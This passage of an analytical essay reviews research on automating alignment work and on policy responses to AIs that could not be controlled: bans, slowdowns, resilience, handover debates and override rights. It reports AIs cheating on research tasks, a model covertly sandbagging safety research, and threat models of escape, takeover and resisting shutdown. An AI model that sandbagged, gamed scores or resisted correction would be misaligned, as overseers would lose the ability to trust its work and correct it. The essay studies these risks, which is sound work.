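A smaller test is more relevant to Wentworth's chain of generations. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment check, close to the 72% that the released version scored after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is some evidence that each generation can help align the next. But Opus was only slightly more capable than Sonnet, and the check may have missed faults that nobody thought to look for.

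These results support Shlegeris and Greenblatt, because they show that AIs can already do useful safety research. They are much weaker evidence against Wentworth's argument, since he expects AIs to do well where success is easy to measure. In the comments on his essay, he predicted that AIs would make verifiable discoveries in other fields while still producing slop about alignment. Where nobody can verify the answer, training rewards whatever the evaluators approve of. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

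Even measurable research needs careful supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the AI reran a method hoping to get a better score by chance, and none produced a method that the study reported as a success. This is fairly reassuring, but the AIs weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* gives a less reassuring account of three projects at the organisation Arcadia Impact. The AIs sometimes cheated brazenly, and raising the score often failed to answer the question the researchers cared about. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through the records often formed mistaken impressions. This is close to what Wentworth fears, because the people checking the work misunderstood it.

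Carlsmith's next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also distinguishes research that people can check from research they can't. He is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof, and suggests having AIs do a huge amount of it to help automate the more conceptual work safely. The study by Chen and colleagues supports the first half of this plan. Slop would be most dangerous in the second half, the conceptual work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even AIs that aren't scheming could produce a "catastrophically misleading" case for the safety of the next system, if their research contains undetected systematic errors.

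One way to study the less measurable work is to test whether AIs can recognise good research ideas. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI-written safety research proposals in which experienced researchers had clearly preferred one proposal to the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing.

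This result supports Wentworth's argument. The scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. Results were better for pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, where Fable 5 scored 69%. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the full test, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The test is too small to rank the models reliably, but it gives no sign that judgement improves automatically with general ability.

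The human results may be just as important. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. After discussion, it rose to 68% for preferences they felt strongly confident about, and to 77% when Baig and colleagues also kept only pairs with a large difference in score. If experts barely agree about which proposals are good, they may struggle to recognise slop. The increase after discussion suggests that they could do better with more time, which a longer period of control would provide.

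*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness in research more generally. Experts rated AI proposals and papers that people later published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, a pattern consistent with work that looks better than it is.

AIs have become very good at hacking, which could help them escape, but their judgement about safety research remains poor. They may therefore become dangerous before they can do the most important parts of that research. During that time, developers could still benefit from control if they mainly gave AIs work that people can check and did more of the conceptual work themselves.

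Other evidence from 2026 favours Shlegeris. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses signs that a leading model was quietly doing worse safety research than it could. This makes deliberate sabotage harder to dismiss as a minor problem, though it doesn't show that the model was scheming to gain power. It also makes slop harder to deal with, because researchers who find a mistake in an AI's work now have to ask whether the AI made it on purpose.

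## What should be done about AIs that could not be controlled?

People could refuse to build AIs that no safeguards could restrain, wait until they knew how to give such AIs trustworthy goals, slow development as AIs approached the level of capability at which control fails, or try to raise that level by making the world more resilient. Most proposals combine at least two of these answers. Their supporters disagree mainly about how long it will take to solve alignment and whether competing companies and countries would wait.

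### Prohibiting superintelligence

An AI too capable to control would be safe only if it had safe goals, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and wants governments to respond aggressively.

Anthony Aguirre thinks that even a superintelligence under perfect control would be dangerous in today's world. The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* in his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human* describes four ways a race between countries could end. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) The racers could stop, one could win and stop the others, they could destroy one another's ability to continue, or they could all reach superintelligence at about the same time. A country that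 saw a rival about to win would expect to be at the rival's mercy, so it would have a strong reason to attack first, however good the rival's safeguards were.

Aguirre would enforce a ban by limiting computing power, because advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make. He proposes that no AI should use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in total, including its training, or run at more than 10^20 operations a second. Scaling up his rough figures, about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that speed, and a system running that fast would reach the limit on total operations in about 116 days. Chips could also require a licence that regulators renew at short intervals, so that regulators could turn a system off by withholding the next renewal.

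The ban would allow AIs that are highly capable, general or autonomous, but not all three. Aguirre expects these tools to provide most of what people want from AI, though he accepts that some medical advances would come later and considers the delay a real drawback.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work on technical governance at MIRI, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but preserve current, safe uses. The countries wouldn't trust each other, so the plan relies heavily on verification.

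In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. This makes sense if an AI too capable to control could also avoid detection, since the first clear warning might then come too late. But nobody can say at what level of capability control becomes hopeless, so a cautious ban would also cover many AIs that safeguards could have controlled.

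The main objection is that a ban might not hold. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The worry about authoritarian states counts strongly against a ban that only democracies obey, but less against an agreement that includes China.

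Computing limits would also become less effective over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after five years a system at the limit could do what would take 243 times as much computation today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and if Byrnes is right that a superintelligence might run on a single consumer chip, they would eventually have to regulate ordinary computers. Aguirre accepts that the limits would get harder to maintain. Such a ban is probably best seen as a way to gain time.

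### Waiting until alignment works

Carlsmith concludes that control is most promising for AIs that are not yet superintelligent. He thinks people will probably also need "a mature science of motivation control" by the time they build full superintelligences.

Safeguards that deter weaker AIs would barely lower a galaxy-brained AI's chance of a successful takeover. Carlsmith also discusses rewarding AIs for cooperating, for example by making deals with them. But to deter an AI that was almost certain to succeed, people would have to make cooperation worth nearly as much to it as a takeover, which could mean offering it nearly everything it could take. Without such an offer, only the AI's own goals would keep it from taking over.

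Relying on alignment alone means giving up control as a second line of defence. If alignment and control each had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail 1% of the time. Without control, the risk would be 10%, and alignment's chance of failing would have to fall to 1% to make up for it. It would be hard to test whether it had, because an AI that behaves well while people can stop it might not behave well once they can't.

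Carlsmith hopes that people can build up to a mature science with help from weaker AIs. Aguirre rejects the version of this plan in which each AI aligns the next. He imagines a fern that gets a small child to look after it. The child writes instructions for a slightly older child, who does the same for the next, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. The company will serve the fern only to the extent that the people at the top happen to care about ferns. The analogy is somewhat unfair, because developers can train an AI's successor rather than just leave it instructions, but it does show how the plan could fail even if every step seemed to work.

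In practice, waiting for alignment is close to prohibition. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risks, and Carlsmith's standard would also rule out building a full superintelligence today. The two differ mainly in who decides when the science is good enough. Under a treaty, governments would decide, whereas a company acting alone would judge its own work while its competitors caught up.

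### Slowing down

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In a November essay, he proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AIs improving AIs, and broader measures to pace development.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused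 For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate how long the six-week delay will postpone dangerous AI. The median is only two to three days, though this is probably a slight underestimate, according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and with it most of the progress that leads to dangerous capabilities.

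Amodei also proposes a waiting period after each new model, during which its developer could not use it to improve future models. He suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will experiment with 14. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence ("ASI").

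| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait after every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
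| 60-day wait after every model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A waiting period slows AI progress more than a single delay because it applies to every new model. But researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even many 60-day waits delay progress by only about four months in total. These forecasts are uncertain and come from one model of AI progress. They also leave out the security work Anthropic wanted to do during its delay, which could make a theft less likely after six weeks even if the next model arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

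Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that slowing AI development is no substitute for stopping it. He imagines driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop. Amodei's first essay seemed to him like slowing to 50 km/h, and the second like slowing to 85.

Whether slowing down helps depends on how far the driver can see. With two seconds to react and firm braking, a car needs roughly 95 metres to stop from 90 km/h, just under 90 metres from 85 km/h, and about 40 metres from 50 km/h. A driver who can see 60 metres ahead is safe at 50 km/h but not at 85, and one who can see only 10 metres isn't safe at any of these speeds. Similarly, a moderate slowdown is valuable if AIs give clear warnings before they reach the threshold and companies stop when they see one. Since a warning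 may not come, Häggström's objection seems strong against small slowdowns but weaker against large ones.

Slowing down by years would probably require other countries to agree. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't wait much longer than that alone without losing its lead. Lifland thinks people need many years to make the risk very small. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

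Many employees of leading AI companies want at least the option of slowing automated AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of them, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing this research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the strategy behind Amodei's proposals, in which Anthropic stays near the front of the field so that its rivals will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that this also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, which is a bad trade if even the best company's practices are inadequate. This objection is important because better practices would help little with an AI that no practices could control.

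### Making the world harder to overwhelm

An AI can take over only if the world outside the data centre is vulnerable enough. Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's local surroundings, such as the company's computers, from the broader environment, which people can also strengthen. For example, they could monitor computing worldwide for signs of escaped AIs, or fix weaknesses in software before an AI attacks it. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AIs that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

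A country can improve its own defences without waiting for a treaty. Many of the improvements would be useful even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, because they would also protect the country from human criminals.

The objection is that defences may only postpone the problem. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that AIs are at 100 and the threshold is at 150. If AIs gain 20 points a year and the threshold doesn't move, they reach it in two and a half years. If better defences raise the threshold by 10 points a year, AIs reach it in five. Slowing AI progress to 10 points a year would also give five years on its own. With both measures the gap would never close, so better defences and slower progress achieve more together than separately.

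The gap could stay open like this only while there were still ways to improve the defences. If some level of capability would defeat every feasible defence, preparation could not raise the threshold above that level.

### AIs that could build uncontrollable successors

If an AI is still controllable but could build successors that aren't, limiting its work is more appropriate than banning it. Amodei's speed limit is one example. Lifland quotes his description of AIs that autonomously build their successors, which then build their own, "all without any human intervention and understanding". Amodei says that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company would be unwise to allow it. A waiting period keeps the new model away from work that could produce an uncontrollable successor, while leaving it available for other work, such as medical research.

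It is difficult to decide which uses of AI in AI development to restrict. AI already does much of the routine work, and according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code in September. A rule against "AI building AI" would prohibit ordinary programming. Requiring a person to approve each successor might accomplish little if that person didn't understand the design.

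Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research than have rules that stop a model when its safety measures fall short. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a particular model is, which people currently do poorly. Limits on training alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that was legal to train might discover how to train the next one with much less computing power. This may be why Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research.

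Security also matters more for these AIs than one would expect from their abilities alone. Even if a company kept its model away from AI research, someone who stole a copy could use it entirely for that purpose. A well-guarded AI could still do lasting harm if it helped design a successor and influenced its goals. Its developers would therefore have reason to care about its alignment long before they became unable to control it.

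### Should people hand over power deliberately?

So far the worry has been that AIs would take power against people's wishes, but in November 2026 a public dispute began over whether people should ever give it to them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

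Some people argue that once AIs are demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be irrational or even unethical to keep control from them. They point to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills cites a February interview in which Amodei said that society should turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

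Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that the Axios report had confused letting AI govern with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks.

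Amodei's distinction is reasonable, and it shows the limits of the comparison with cars. Cars make millions of similar journeys, everyone can recognise a crash, and a passenger can get out at the end. Governments make many decisions only once, people disagree about what counts as a good result, and a country that has handed over power may not be able to take it back.

The distinction could still wear away gradually. Aguirre expects competition to push companies and armies to delegate more and more to AI, until a leader who keeps getting good advice does little but click "yes, go ahead". AI would then be making most of the important decisions, even though nobody had decided to let it govern.

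### What is a right to override worth?

A common compromise is to let AI make decisions while people keep the right to overrule it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines what happens to this right when people can't judge the decisions. Rost imagines a superintelligence with authority over one limited area, such as checking compliance with treaties. People can override or dissolve the arrangement and must renew it periodically. Rost assumes the AI is at least trying to do its job.

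Even so, Rost argues, a formal right to override is not enough without the practical ability to use it well. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are harmful, and people can't tell which. If they overrule 100 at random, they will stop about one harmful decision and 99 good ones. If they overrule only the decisions that the AI marks as doubtful, the AI is effectively supervising itself. They could still shut the whole system down without understanding any of its decisions, but they would have to know when to do so and be able to manage without the system.

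Oversight works better for existing institutions because the supervisors are about as capable as the people they supervise. Politicians can check whether a central bank has met its inflation target, question its leaders, and replace them. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence, all of these checks would weaken together, because each relies on people being able to assess its performance.

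Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which better tools might reveal, from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. Only the second creates a lasting problem of legitimacy, meaning the right to govern. Rost thinks a superintelligence would normally reason in this second way, because its advantage comes from thinking in ways people can't. That may be too pessimistic for some decisions, since people can often check a result without following the reasoning behind it. Rost accepts something close to this, suggesting that an AI's authority might have to be limited to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

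One could object that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so an AI that nobody can understand was bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests aren't rigged, because they give mixed results for courts, central banks and other existing institutions. This only partly answers the objection, because much of the conclusion still follows from assuming that people can't understand the AI.

The right to override an AI is also useless if the AI successfully resists. Rost gives three conditions under which a superintelligence would accept correction: it wants to, its design makes resistance impossible however capable it is, or it isn't capable enough to resist. Only the first could hold for a galaxy-brained AI, so a constitutional right to switch it off would depend on its alignment. Rost mentions that an AI might conclude that it should accept correction because it valued people's trust,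 but its acceptance would still depend on its goals.

Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. By this standard, building a galaxy-brained AI would hand over power to it, whatever its legal authority. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task would then depend on the AI's goodwill, because a system built only to design drugs could govern people if it chose to.
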